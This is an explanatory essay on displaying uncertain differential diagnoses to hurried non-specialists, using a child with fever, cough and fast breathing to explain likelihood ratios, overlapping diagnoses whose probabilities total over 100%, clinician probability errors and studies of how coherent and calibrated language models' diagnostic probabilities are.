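# Showing an uncertain differential diagnosis to hurried users who are not specialists

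## Who reads a differential diagnosis in a hurry, and what it has to tell them

A differential diagnosis is a list of the illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms and signs. Clinicians ask questions, examine the patient and run tests until one explanation (sometimes two) is likely enough to act on. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives such a list in its *Pocket Book of Hospital Care for Children* (2013), for young children with a cough or difficulty in breathing. It has more than a dozen entries, including pneumonia, malaria, asthma, tuberculosis, heart failure and an inhaled object, with the findings that favour each. Fast breathing appears under both pneumonia and malaria, so counting a child's breaths cannot by itself distinguish them.

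AI systems now write differential diagnoses on request, for hospital doctors and for anyone with a phone. Many readers have no specialist training in the problem and only minutes to act. The list has to show them that the illness is probably one thing, quite possibly another, and conceivably something much worse.

### From a probability before a test to a probability after it

Clinicians narrow the list by updating the probability of each illness. The pre-test probability is the chance that the patient has the illness, given everything known before the next test, such as age, place, season and symptoms. The test result changes this to a post-test probability. How far the probability moves depends on the test's likelihood ratios, which *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines using the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the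 illness who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

- Positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- Negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity
- Post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio, where odds = probability / (1 − probability)

The last line is a convenient form of Bayes' theorem. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) described a patient to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. She is 35, smokes, and has had five days of productive cough, fever and worsening breathlessness, with quiet breath sounds low in the right lung. Using published studies, an expert panel estimated her chance of pneumonia before any X-ray at 25% to 42%, and the likelihood ratios of a chest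 X-ray at 2.57 (positive) and 0.33 (negative). At 25%, her odds of pneumonia are 0.333. A positive X-ray multiplies them by 2.57 to give 0.857, which is a probability of 0.857/1.857, or 46%. A negative X-ray multiplies them by 0.33 to give 0.11, which is a probability of 10%. At 42%, the same calculation gives 65% after a positive X-ray and 19% after a negative one.

The practitioners' median estimates were 80% before the X-ray, 95% after a positive one and 50% after a negative one. They adjusted in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, at least when the X-ray was negative. Their initial estimate was the bigger error, and nearly three in four said they would give antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. Another question needed no clinical judgement. It described an illness that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy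 people. Of 1,000 people tested, one with the illness and about 50 without it would test positive, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of illness. The median answer was 95%. Over half of these respondents were still in training and they were filling in a paper form, but *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same tendency to overestimate among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, in all six scenarios. A display that gives a test's accuracy and leaves readers to calculate the probability of illness relies on a skill that most of these clinicians did not show.

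Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out to be true. If a system gives many patients a 30% chance of pneumonia, about 30 in every 100 of them should have it. By that standard, an estimate of 80% for the woman with the cough is badly calibrated, even if a sensible person gives it.

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), it is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, and is usually unintentional. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts it as an equal failure. Anchoring means letting the first answer one sees pull the final judgement towards it. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a clinician who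 settles early on a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting findings that point to aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

### The people who read the list

A medic far from a hospital has few tests, uncertain supplies and perhaps no safe way to transfer the patient. *AI is already in the theatre of war* also describes rotating teams of mixed skill and attacks on the health service, and argues that the worst shortage is often of timely help with clinical reasoning. *A roadmap for medical large language models* instead identifies the main value of such systems in military medicine as summarising the case and preparing the handover to a distant specialist. Both uses are plausible, so a medic's list may also be read by a specialist over a radio link, who knows much more but cannot see the patient.

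Rural health centres often have no doctor. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline differential diagnosis tool for sub-Saharan Africa, where some rural areas have fewer than one physician for every 25,000 people. Likely users of such a tool include nurses and clinical officers, who diagnose and treat without a medical degree. Community health workers have even less training, and many already carry a decision aid. The chart booklet in WHO's *Integrated management of childhood illness* (2014) gives no probabilities and has the worker ask a fixed set of questions, count the child's breaths for one minute and put a coloured strap round the child's arm to check for malnutrition.

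A generalist on a busy shift knows a lot of medicine but has little attention to spare. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, without laboratory tests or imaging. In some of them, an AI system kept a live differential diagnosis on the screen. The doctor's final three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the AI also took 10.7% longer, which matters in a full clinic. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors without AI could not look anything up, and one author works for the company that makes the system, so the gain in ordinary practice is probably smaller.

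Doctors do not always read what the system writes, either. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 American clinicians use language models on complicated hospital cases. In 70% of encounters they scanned the answer for a cue and ignored the rest; one described "skimming until I see the number or the drug name I care about". These were 90-minute video sessions with no lives at stake, and a real shift leaves less time for reading.

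Some readers are lay people using a chatbot. *HandsOnAid* (2026) describes a first-aid assistant small enough to run on a phone without a connection, because after an earthquake or on a boat the person holding the phone may be the only help there is. That person cannot examine the patient properly and may not know which facts matter, which affects the advice the chatbot gives. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that the diagnostic accuracy of six models fell markedly when patients described their illness in a biased way, but only slightly in ordinary back-and-forth conversation. The study used simulated patients and cases from examination questions, but the effect is plausible in real use, since a parent who is sure a child has malaria will tend to describe the symptoms that fit.

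Few of these readers can check the advice, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that people defer to advice more when it is harder to check. Specialists also defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The experimenters planted those errors in 12 of 40 cases, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real product. But a radiologist can at least check a suggestion against the image, while a health worker who reads "meningitis, 2%" has nothing comparable to check it against.

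### A child with fever, cough and fast breathing

Consider an invented patient, with invented numbers. A three-year-old who lives in a malaria area has fever, cough and fast breathing, which at that age means 40 breaths a minute or more. Of 100 children like this one:

| What the child has | Children out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Malaria only | 30 |
| Pneumonia only | 25 |
| Both malaria and pneumonia | 15 |
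| Neither (2 of these children have meningitis) | 30 |

Of every 100 children, 45 have malaria, 40 have pneumonia and 30 have neither. These numbers add up to 115 because the first two both include the 15 children who have both illnesses.

This table does not come from a study, but its pattern is realistic. Bottomley, Kamau and colleagues (2025), in *Misclassification of malaria as pneumonia in children in sub-Saharan Africa*, modelled children who meet WHO's clinical definition of pneumonia in a place where 24% of young children carry malaria parasites, the average for malarial Africa. They estimated that 48% of such cases are pneumonia without malaria, 25% are both, and 28% are malaria that looks like pneumonia. The two diagnoses also overlap in hospital records. In *Diagnosis of pneumonia and malaria in Nigerian hospitals*, 32% of children with a diagnosis of pneumonia also had one of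 malaria. Including meningitis in the table is realistic too, since *Evidence of and deaths from malaria and severe pneumonia co-infections* lists it among the illnesses whose signs can overlap with those of malaria.

A positive malaria test, assumed here to be perfect for simplicity, would confirm malaria but do little to rule out pneumonia. Of the 45 children who test positive, 15 also have pneumonia, so the chance of pneumonia drops only from 40% to 33%. Of the 55 who test negative, 25 have pneumonia (45%) and 2 have meningitis (nearly 4%). Real tests do worse because they detect parasites in the blood. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* distinguishes detecting parasites from identifying malaria as the cause of a fever, which depends on how common infection is locally. Where many healthy children carry parasites, a child can test positive when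 something else is causing the illness.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Malaria, 45%" on a screen leaves open which illness this child has. Even if the table of 100 children were exactly right, it wouldn't show which of the 100 is in the clinic. More facts about the child reduce this uncertainty. Among children who met the pneumonia definition and had malaria parasites, Bottomley and colleagues found that chest indrawing (the lower chest wall sinking as the child breathes in) multiplied the odds of pneumonia on X-ray by about 18.

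The probability itself may also be unreliable. That factor of 18 has a confidence interval from 1.9 to 176, because only 18 children in the data had both parasites and an X-ray showing pneumonia, so the direction is credible but the size is close to unknown. The probability also varies by place, even when the signs are identical. At the three African study sites, where few children carried parasites, Bottomley and colleagues estimated that 97.5% of children who met the pneumonia definition really had it. In their model of a typical malaria area the figure is 72%, and it falls to 57% if true pneumonia is half as common as they assumed. An AI system that learned from one district can therefore give precise but wrong advice in another. Only better data about the district can reveal the error; examining the child more carefully can't. The screen shows the same 45% whether it rests on thousands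 of local records or on very little data.

The right illness may also be missing from the list, and a reader in a hurry then has no reason to think of it. The remainder is the probability that the illness is not on the list. If the child's list names only malaria and pneumonia, the remainder is 30%. Adding meningitis lowers it only to 28%, but shows the reader the most dangerous possibility. Careful people leave out the remainder too. Bottomley and colleagues assumed that every child who met the definition and had no parasites truly had pneumonia, which sets the remainder to zero, though they acknowledge that sepsis, anaemia and kerosene poisoning can look the same.

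### What the screen has to answer

When Rahdari and colleagues showed twelve clinicians in one country recommendations with percentages attached, one replied, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." Others asked which option the system would choose. The sample is small, but the complaint is reasonable, because a probability helps someone who must act only if it is tied to an action.

The reader needs to know that the three-year-old likely has malaria, pneumonia or both, with a substantial chance of neither. The reader also needs to know which conditions are dangerous, but meningitis, at 2%, would be at the bottom of any list sorted by probability. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* includes the ranking of life-threatening conditions among the skills that emergency training depends on. A community health worker or a parent has not had that training, so the display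 has to do the ranking for them.

WHO's chart is most useful for deciding what to do now. If the child has no danger sign, the worker does a malaria test, gives an antimalarial if it is positive, and gives amoxicillin for the fast breathing whatever the test result. The worker never has to choose between the two illnesses, so the chart also works for the 15 children who have both. It uses no percentages.

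Last, the reader needs to know what would change the answer. A child who has a convulsion, is unusually sleepy, vomits everything or cannot drink needs urgent referral, whatever the percentages are. If the worker is treating for pneumonia and has no pulse oximeter (the fingertip device that measures blood oxygen), WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) suggests looking for head nodding, flaring nostrils, grunting or, at this child's age, 60 or more breaths a minute, as signs of low oxygen. The caregiver also needs to know to bring the child back in three days, or at once if the child gets sicker or cannot drink.

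## Why the probabilities of overlapping diagnoses can add up to more than 100%

The list for the three-year-old with fever, cough and fast breathing gives malaria 45%, pneumonia 40% and neither 30%. These add up to 115% because 15 in 100 such children have both illnesses and are counted under each. Probabilities are limited to a total of 100% only when the possibilities rule each other out, so this total is correct even though it looks like a bug.

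The rule for any two illnesses is:

- P(malaria or pneumonia) = P(malaria) + P(pneumonia) − P(both)

Here that gives 45 + 40 − 15 = 70%, and the 30% with neither bring the total to 100%.

A programmer who notices the 115% may try to correct it by dividing every entry by 1.15. This gives 39%, 35% and 26%, which are all too low, since 45 of the 100 children still have malaria. The rescaled list also loses information. A reader can work out from 45, 40 and 30 that 15% have both, but 39, 35 and 26 look like three alternatives, and a health worker who has just confirmed malaria might reasonably stop thinking about pneumonia.

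The probabilities of the illnesses on a list add up to the average number of those illnesses per patient. If 45 of 100 children have malaria and 40 have pneumonia, the probabilities add up to 85%, or 0.85 illnesses per child. The total can exceed 100% because a child can have more than one illness. *Clinical spectrum and management outcomes of acute febrile illness Among children* lists 617 diagnoses for 436 Tanzanian children with fever, or about 1.4 each.

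### Why totals rise, and why they fall short

Doctors learn to look for one illness that explains all of a patient's symptoms. They also learn Hickam's dictum, which *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* quotes as "A man can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases." The patient in that report had a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and a bleeding gut at the same time. He had vomited blood and had chest pain and trouble breathing, which together suggested a single diagnosis, a torn oesophagus.

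Coexisting illnesses are common enough to show up in ordinary records. In *Diagnosis of pneumonia and malaria in Nigerian hospitals*, 10,561 children had an admission diagnosis of malaria, pneumonia or both. Malaria was diagnosed in 88.3% of them and pneumonia in 17.0%. These figures add up to 105.3% because 5.4% of the children had both diagnoses (the 0.1-point difference is due to rounding). The true overlap was probably larger. Another 349 children were diagnosed with malaria but not pneumonia, yet met WHO's criteria for severe pneumonia. Those criteria are a guide to treatment, and children with severe malaria can also meet them, so some of the 349 will have had malaria alone. But one would expect to see such cases if busy junior doctors tend to stop at the first diagnosis that fits.

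A total can also exceed 100% because one entry is a subtype of another. If 5 of the 45 children with malaria have the severe form, listing both "malaria" and "severe malaria" adds 5 points to the total without covering any more children. Listing a cause and its complication has a similar effect. Malaria destroys red blood cells, and in the Nigerian hospitals, about 12% of the children who had malaria without pneumonia and were tested for anaemia had severe anaemia. "Malaria" and "severe anaemia" are both worth listing, since the anaemia may need a transfusion, but some children are counted under both.

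Each probability in a list may be the chance that the patient has a condition or the chance that the condition is causing the symptoms. A child can carry malaria parasites while something else causes the fever, so "has parasites, 60%" and "is ill from malaria, 45%" can both be true of the same child. The total of a list that mixes the two kinds of probability means very little. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* proposes ranking diseases by the probability that each one is causing the symptoms, and gives a score of zero to any disease that could not have caused any of them.

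A total can fall below 100% when a list leaves out some diagnoses. A list that names only malaria and pneumonia adds up to 85%, but the 15% of children who have both are counted twice. So 70% have at least one of the two diseases and 30% have neither, twice the 15% a reader would get by subtracting the total from 100%. That subtraction works only if the entries exclude one another. For the same reason, a total of exactly 100% doesn't prove that a list is complete.

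Some checks still work when diagnoses overlap, and software can run all of them before anything reaches the screen:

- Diagnoses that exclude one another total at most 100%, and exactly 100% once the list includes the remainder.
- A nested diagnosis never exceeds its parent. Severe malaria cannot be likelier than malaria.
- "Both" never exceeds either illness. For this child it cannot be above 40%.
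- "Neither" never exceeds what the likeliest illness leaves over. With malaria at 45%, it cannot be above 55%.

A list that passes these checks is coherent, meaning that some possible population of patients would fit all of its numbers, but it may still be inaccurate.

### How the software decides

Whether a list can total more than 100% usually depends on a choice that a programmer made long before anyone designed a screen. Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, trace the idea of diagnosis by Bayes' theorem to Ledley and Lusted in 1959. Many of the early programs built on it, including de Dombal's 1972 system for acute abdominal pain, assumed that each patient has exactly one disease from a fixed list. They calculated:

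- Probability of a disease = (how common it is × how often it produces these findings) ÷ (the same product, added up over every disease on the list)

The division forces the total to 100%, so raising the probability of one disease leaves less for the others. If the three-year-old tests positive on a perfect malaria test, such a program puts malaria at 100% and pneumonia at zero, even though a third of the children who test positive also have pneumonia.

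Assuming that a patient can have only one disease keeps the calculation small, because ten diseases then need ten probabilities instead of the 1,024 needed if any combination is possible. The assumption is still used. Collins and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes a small probability program for each patient, and their printed example assumes that a teenager with chest pain has only one of four ailments. For a teenage athlete, the program starts with weights of 0.0001 for "heart attack", 0.01 for "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), 0.1 for "sports injury" and 0.1 for "other". It then assumes that a clicking noise in the chest occurs in 10%, 90%, 20% and 1% of these cases, respectively. Multiplying the weights by these percentages and rescaling the results to total 100% gives sports injury 67%, collapsed lung 30%, other 3% and heart attack 0.03%. That ranking is sensible,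 but the program cannot represent a teenager whose sports injury collapsed the lung.

The physician who reviewed the system's output, who was also one of its authors, disliked "other" for different reasons, because nobody can act on it as a diagnosis and its probability was much too high. Collins and colleagues explain that each run produced its own list, so "other" in one run included conditions that another run had named. The probability of "other" is only meaningful when the list of named diagnoses is fixed.

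Noisy-OR networks drop the one-disease assumption without needing 1,024 numbers. Each illness is a separate yes or no, and each illness that is present gets its own independent chance of producing a symptom. The symptom is absent only if every cause fails to produce it:

- P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − background chance) × (1 − chance from illness A) × (1 − chance from illness B)

Suppose that 36% of the children who come to a clinic with fever and cough have malaria and 27% have pneumonia, independently of each other. Malaria makes a child breathe fast half the time and pneumonia 80% of the time, and 40% breathe fast for some other reason, such as the fever itself. A child with both illnesses breathes fast unless all three causes fail, so the chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 94%. For 1,000 children:

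| What the child has | Children | Chance of fast breathing | Children breathing fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria only | 263 | 70% | 184 |
| Pneumonia only | 173 | 88% | 152 |
| Both | 97 | 94% | 91 |
| Neither | 467 | 40% | 187 |

Among the 614 who breathe fast, the shares are 30%, 25%, 15% and 30%, as in the three-year-old's table. The network now handles a positive malaria test correctly. The test leaves 275 children, 91 of whom have pneumonia, the same 33% as in the count of 100 children. Pneumonia becomes a little less likely because malaria accounts for some of the fast breathing. The weak point is the assumption that the two illnesses are independent. Malnutrition, for instance, could make a child vulnerable to both, and a network that leaves it out would then put the probability of "both" too low.

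Modern classifiers learn a score for each diagnosis from data, and their designers choose how to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax makes the scores compete and sigmoid treats each one alone:

- Softmax: probability of diagnosis i = exp(score i) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all the diagnoses)
- Sigmoid: probability of diagnosis i = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score i))

Take scores of −0.20 for malaria, −0.41 for pneumonia and −0.85 for neither. Sigmoid turns them into 45%, 40% and 30%. Softmax turns the same scores into 43%, 35% and 22%. If a positive blood test now raises the malaria score to 3 and changes nothing else, sigmoid gives malaria 95% and leaves pneumonia at 40%. Softmax gives malaria 95% and cuts pneumonia to 3%, although nobody has learned anything about the child's lungs. (A real classifier would learn different scores for each method, so the exact figures are only an illustration.)

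Sigmoid also has a problem, because its outputs don't have to be consistent with one another. In this example, "neither" stays at 30% while malaria is at 95%, which is impossible. Softmax is sound if its options exclude one another, but not if they are illnesses that overlap. A softmax over "malaria only", "pneumonia only", "both" and "neither" can represent this child's probabilities exactly.

### Totals that are wrong

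People, including doctors, also produce totals above 100% by mistake. In an error called subadditivity, they give the separate parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they would give the whole.

The standard explanation is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994. In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is roughly how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)). The crucial assumption is that a vague description has less support than a list of what it covers.

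In an invented example, three illnesses are equally likely and each has a support of 1. Someone judging the first against "something else" should give "something else" a support of 2, the sum of the other two. But the vague phrase brings less to mind, so they give it, say, 1.5. The first illness then gets 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%. Judged the same way, the other two also get 40% each, so the total is 120%. With only two illnesses, "something else" means the other illness, and the total stays at 100%.

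Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors and medical students. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The others saw the same list with appendicitis, kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease added. Everyone knew that the woman had exactly one condition and that their answers should total 100%.

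"None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" on the long one. The doctors gave these possibilities 50% when none were named and a total of 69% when three were. The instruction to make the probabilities total 100% did not prevent the error, because doctors who gave too little to the unnamed diagnoses gave too much to the named ones. Those with the short list rated gastroenteritis, a fairly harmless diagnosis, about twice as likely as those with the long list did (31% versus 16%). An AI list that reads "malaria, pneumonia, other" probably has the same effect on its readers.

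The next scenario was a 67-year-old retired farmer in hospital with a heart attack. Each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv judged one of four outcomes, and the four exclude one another:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives admission, dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |

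The doctors' estimates total 164%, with a confidence interval from 134% to 194%. No doctor contradicted himself, because each saw only one question. To test whether people just overrate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that he would survive the hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. The excess disappears, as support theory predicts, because with only two outcomes, naming one makes the other obvious.

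In the last experiment, another 148 students decided whether to recommend a head scan for a 43-year-old journalist with lupus, on long-term steroids, who had had two days of fever and headache. One version of the case said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other named sinusitis, inflamed blood vessels in the brain, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. The scan was recommended by 20% of students with the first version and 32% with the second.

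One objection is that a doctor who reads "subdural haematoma" in a case description may assume that somebody had a reason to mention it, which would make the higher estimate a sensible response to a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues answer that the hint should have raised the two-outcome total as well, and that the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. Those are good answers for the probabilities but weaker ones for the head scan, where the longer sentence might have read as advice. For an AI display the dispute matters less than it seems, because the system did choose what to list and its readers are entitled to take that as information. The choice of what to name will influence what they do, whatever probability is shown beside it. The experiment does not show whether 32% is a better rate of scanning than 20%.

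In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003), 84 residents and trained physicians in family medicine, internal medicine and cardiology estimated the probability of each diagnosis for a patient with chest pain. Their totals ranged from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%, and 65% of the doctors exceeded 100%. Chest pain can have two causes at once, so a total of 137% might be partly legitimate, but 290% is not reasonable because it would mean that patients like this one have nearly three of the listed illnesses on average. A total of 44% is coherent if the doctor thought there was more than a 50% chance that the cause was not on the list. The doctors' estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 to 21 percentage points for each diagnosis.

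Doctors also misjudge the chance that two things will both happen. In *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) asked 215 American specialists about outcomes that depend on two events. For a baby coming brow first, the head has to turn to a position that allows delivery, and then the vaginal delivery has to succeed. For a spot on the lung, the spot has to be cancer and the biopsy has to find it. The chance of both events can't be higher than the chance of either one. Yet 78.1% of the physicians gave estimates that broke this rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy. On average, their estimates for both events were 13 to 20 percentage points above the product of their own estimates for each event.

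The definition was fairly strict, since it counted an estimate equal to the probability of one part as an error unless the other part was certain. But it did not count some bad answers, such as 69% for two steps of 70% each, where the product is 49%. Asking 64 obstetricians to estimate the two parts first barely helped. Of these, 70.3% still made the error, compared with 74.6% of those who gave the overall estimate first. Only one physician in the whole study gave the exact product.

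Someone who reads "malaria 45%, pneumonia 40%" cannot work out the chance of both illnesses from those two figures alone, because that chance could be anything from 0% to 40%. Multiplying the figures gives 18%, which is correct only if the two illnesses are independent among children with these symptoms. For this child the chance of both is 15%, and the screen has to show that number if users need it.

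### Whether language models make the same mistakes

When a language model writes "pneumonia, 40%", it generates the number as text, without computing a softmax or sigmoid over diagnoses. Nothing in that process forces its percentages for different diagnoses to be consistent with each other.

In 2024, language models often gave probabilities that were inconsistent with one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events about weather and politics, and of their combinations. They then put the answers into sums that equal zero if the probabilities are consistent, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). (For the child, that is 45 + 40 − 15 − 70 = 0.) Some sums were close to zero and others were well away from it, in the same pattern as people's.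 The larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully consistent.

Newer models largely avoid the simplest error, which is giving exclusive outcomes probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the questions that 553 Americans had answered about which states Trump and Biden would win in 2020. Any two states have four exclusive outcomes, just as two illnesses do. The sum of GPT-5's four probabilities differed from 100% by about 0.1 percentage points on average, while the sum of people's differed by 125 points. GPT-5 still rated two events happening together as more likely than one of those events in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. The researchers told GPT-5 to answer intuitively and let it see its last seven answers, so the test was unusual, and a model asked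 to reason carefully about a patient might do better.

The October 2026 results of Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, show where the difficulty has moved. Potash tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each question in a separate session. Probabilities for exclusive states again totalled about 100%. The harder test was the law of total probability, which links a direct estimate to an estimate that goes by way of a hidden cause. For the child it reads:

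- P(pneumonia) = P(malaria) × P(pneumonia if malaria) + P(no malaria) × P(pneumonia if no malaria)
- 40% = 45% × 33% + 55% × 45%

The probabilities given by GPT-6.1 Sol and by Claude Opus 5.5 were each self-consistent to within about 2 percentage points. Smaller models were less consistent, especially when the evidence was expressed in words like "usually" and the question had several linked parts. On those items, Claude Haiku 5.5's average inconsistency was equivalent to nearly 20 percentage points around a probability of 50%. Some of the inconsistency was noise that disappeared when Potash averaged over rewordings, but part of it persisted for four of the seven models, and longer reasoning did not help. This is a concern for offline phone tools, which have to use small models. It is less clear how far the finding applies to diagnosis. The most similar task was finding the fault in a pump,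 which had exactly one fault by design, and six of the seven models were quite consistent on it.

The wording of the question matters at least as much as the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. They tested TypeSafe's Jev, which returns a probability instead of text. When asked separately whether each label applied, Jev gave probabilities that totalled 114% on average. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, totalled 71% when Li and colleagues read the probability off the first word of its answer. When asked once which label applied, Jev always gave a total of exactly 100%. Choosing between separate questions and a single question is thus like choosing between sigmoid and softmax. Even after the separate answers were rescaled to total 100%, they differed from the answers to the single question by nearly 10 percentage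 points per label.

Language models also have trouble with "both". In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future share prices. They measured incoherence as the profit per unit staked that a gambler could guarantee by treating a model's probabilities as prices. If a set of bets wins whatever happens, the probabilities contradict one another. Suppose the entries on the child's list (malaria 45%, pneumonia 40%, neither 30%) excluded one another. A gambler could then sell a bet on each that pays a third of a unit, collect 1.15 ÷ 3, pay out at most 1 ÷ 3, and keep 0.05 for certain. Since the child can have both illnesses, the gambler may have to pay out on two bets, so the guaranteed profit is zero.

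Andrews and Sarkar found profits from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least, although the models differed very little in accuracy. Incoherence grew when they added questions about two shares or two days jointly, or gave a model a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. Predicting stock prices is very different from diagnosing sick children, but a patient's story is also full of irrelevant details, and asking how likely a child is to have both malaria and pneumonia is a joint question.

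Instead of asking for each diagnosis separately, a developer can ask the model once for the probabilities of the four exclusive states (malaria only, pneumonia only, both, neither), check that they total 100%, and add them to get the rest: malaria is 30% + 15% = 45%, and pneumonia is 25% + 15% = 40%. These numbers will be consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong. A system that gave 25% to each state for every child would be coherent but useless, which is why coherence is separate from calibration. Asking for the same quantity in two ways is still worth doing in the background, because in all seven of Potash's models, answers with a large gap were two to five times further from the truth than consistent ones.

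### Three ways to show the child's case

Once the software has coherent numbers, it can show them in several ways.

| Display | What the health worker sees | What the health worker has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive states | Malaria only 30%, pneumonia only 25%, both 15%, neither 30% | The chance of malaria at all (45%) |
| A yes-or-no probability for each illness | Malaria 45%, pneumonia 40%, neither 30%. A child can have both. | The chance of both (15%) |
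| No numbers | Malaria and pneumonia are both likely and can occur together. It may also be something else. | How likely each one is |

The probabilities of exclusive states add up to 100%, so users won't think the software is broken. Listing "both" also reminds a reader who might have stopped at one illness that the child may have two. But treatment decisions don't follow these categories. A health worker deciding whether to give an antimalarial needs the total probability of malaria, which is 45%, but the display shows 30% for "malaria only", and the health worker has to add the probability of "both" while treating a sick child. Pneumonia drops to 25% and looks like the least likely single illness, although 40 children in 100 have it. The number of rows also doubles with each added illness, from four for two illnesses to sixteen for four. And "malaria only" is easy to misread as meaning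 the child has no other illness. In the Nigerian hospitals, a third of the children diagnosed with malaria but not pneumonia were also diagnosed with sepsis.

Separate probabilities give the reader one number for each treatment decision, and each added diagnosis adds only one more number. They need the note explaining that a patient can have more than one of the illnesses. Without it, readers who expect percentages to total 100% may distrust the list or mentally shrink the entries, and readers who don't add them up may still assume that the patient can have only one.

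Leaving out the numbers, as WHO's chart for community health workers does, removes the problem of totals. But readers then can't tell a 45% probability from a 10% one, which matters when only one course of medicine is left or the journey to hospital is long.

In the experiments cited here, doctors had to produce probabilities themselves. None tested how people interpret a finished list totalling 115%, so the case for any of these displays rests on arithmetic and indirect evidence. For a reader who wants numbers, the best choice seems to be separate probabilities with an extra line for the overlap: "Malaria 45%. Pneumonia 40%. These include 15% who have both. Something else 30%." The extra line explains why the figures total 115% and saves the reader from doing the calculation that most of Arkes's physicians got wrong.

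## How reliable a model's probabilities are, and how precisely to state them

A probability such as "malaria 45%" is worth showing to a health worker only if it is well calibrated. Its calibration depends largely on how the software produced it, and software can do this in several quite different ways.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A developer can ask "Does this patient have sepsis? A. Yes. B. No" and rescale the probabilities of "A" and "B" to total 100%. The resulting token probability measures how likely a letter is to come next in the text, which may have little to do with how often such patients have sepsis. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with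 two open models on the records of 660 American hospital patients. Of these patients, 43% had sepsis, 16% had an irregular heartbeat and 11% had heart failure. The token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the patient's results were.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, as chatbot users do. Gao and colleagues also tried this. Given one patient with an illness and one without it, the sick patient got the higher percentage 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Both models are old now, and newer ones do much better.

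A developer can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If malaria comes first in 14 answers out of 20, the software shows 70%. But agreement measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. Even a model that always names the most likely illness can mislead. If that illness is malaria and a child has a 45% chance of having it, the model would name malaria 20 times out of 20 and the software would show 100%. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) put 52 difficult cases to each model three times. GPT-6 Luna and a small open model, Laya, never changed an answer, but Luna was right in 63.5% of cases and Laya in 9.6%, no better than guessing. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer in six cases and was the most accurate, at 76.9%.

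The last method trains a separate statistical model on the records of patients whose diagnoses are known, so the model learns from how often each illness occurred. Its probabilities can be very good where such records exist, but many rural clinics have none.

### Measuring calibration

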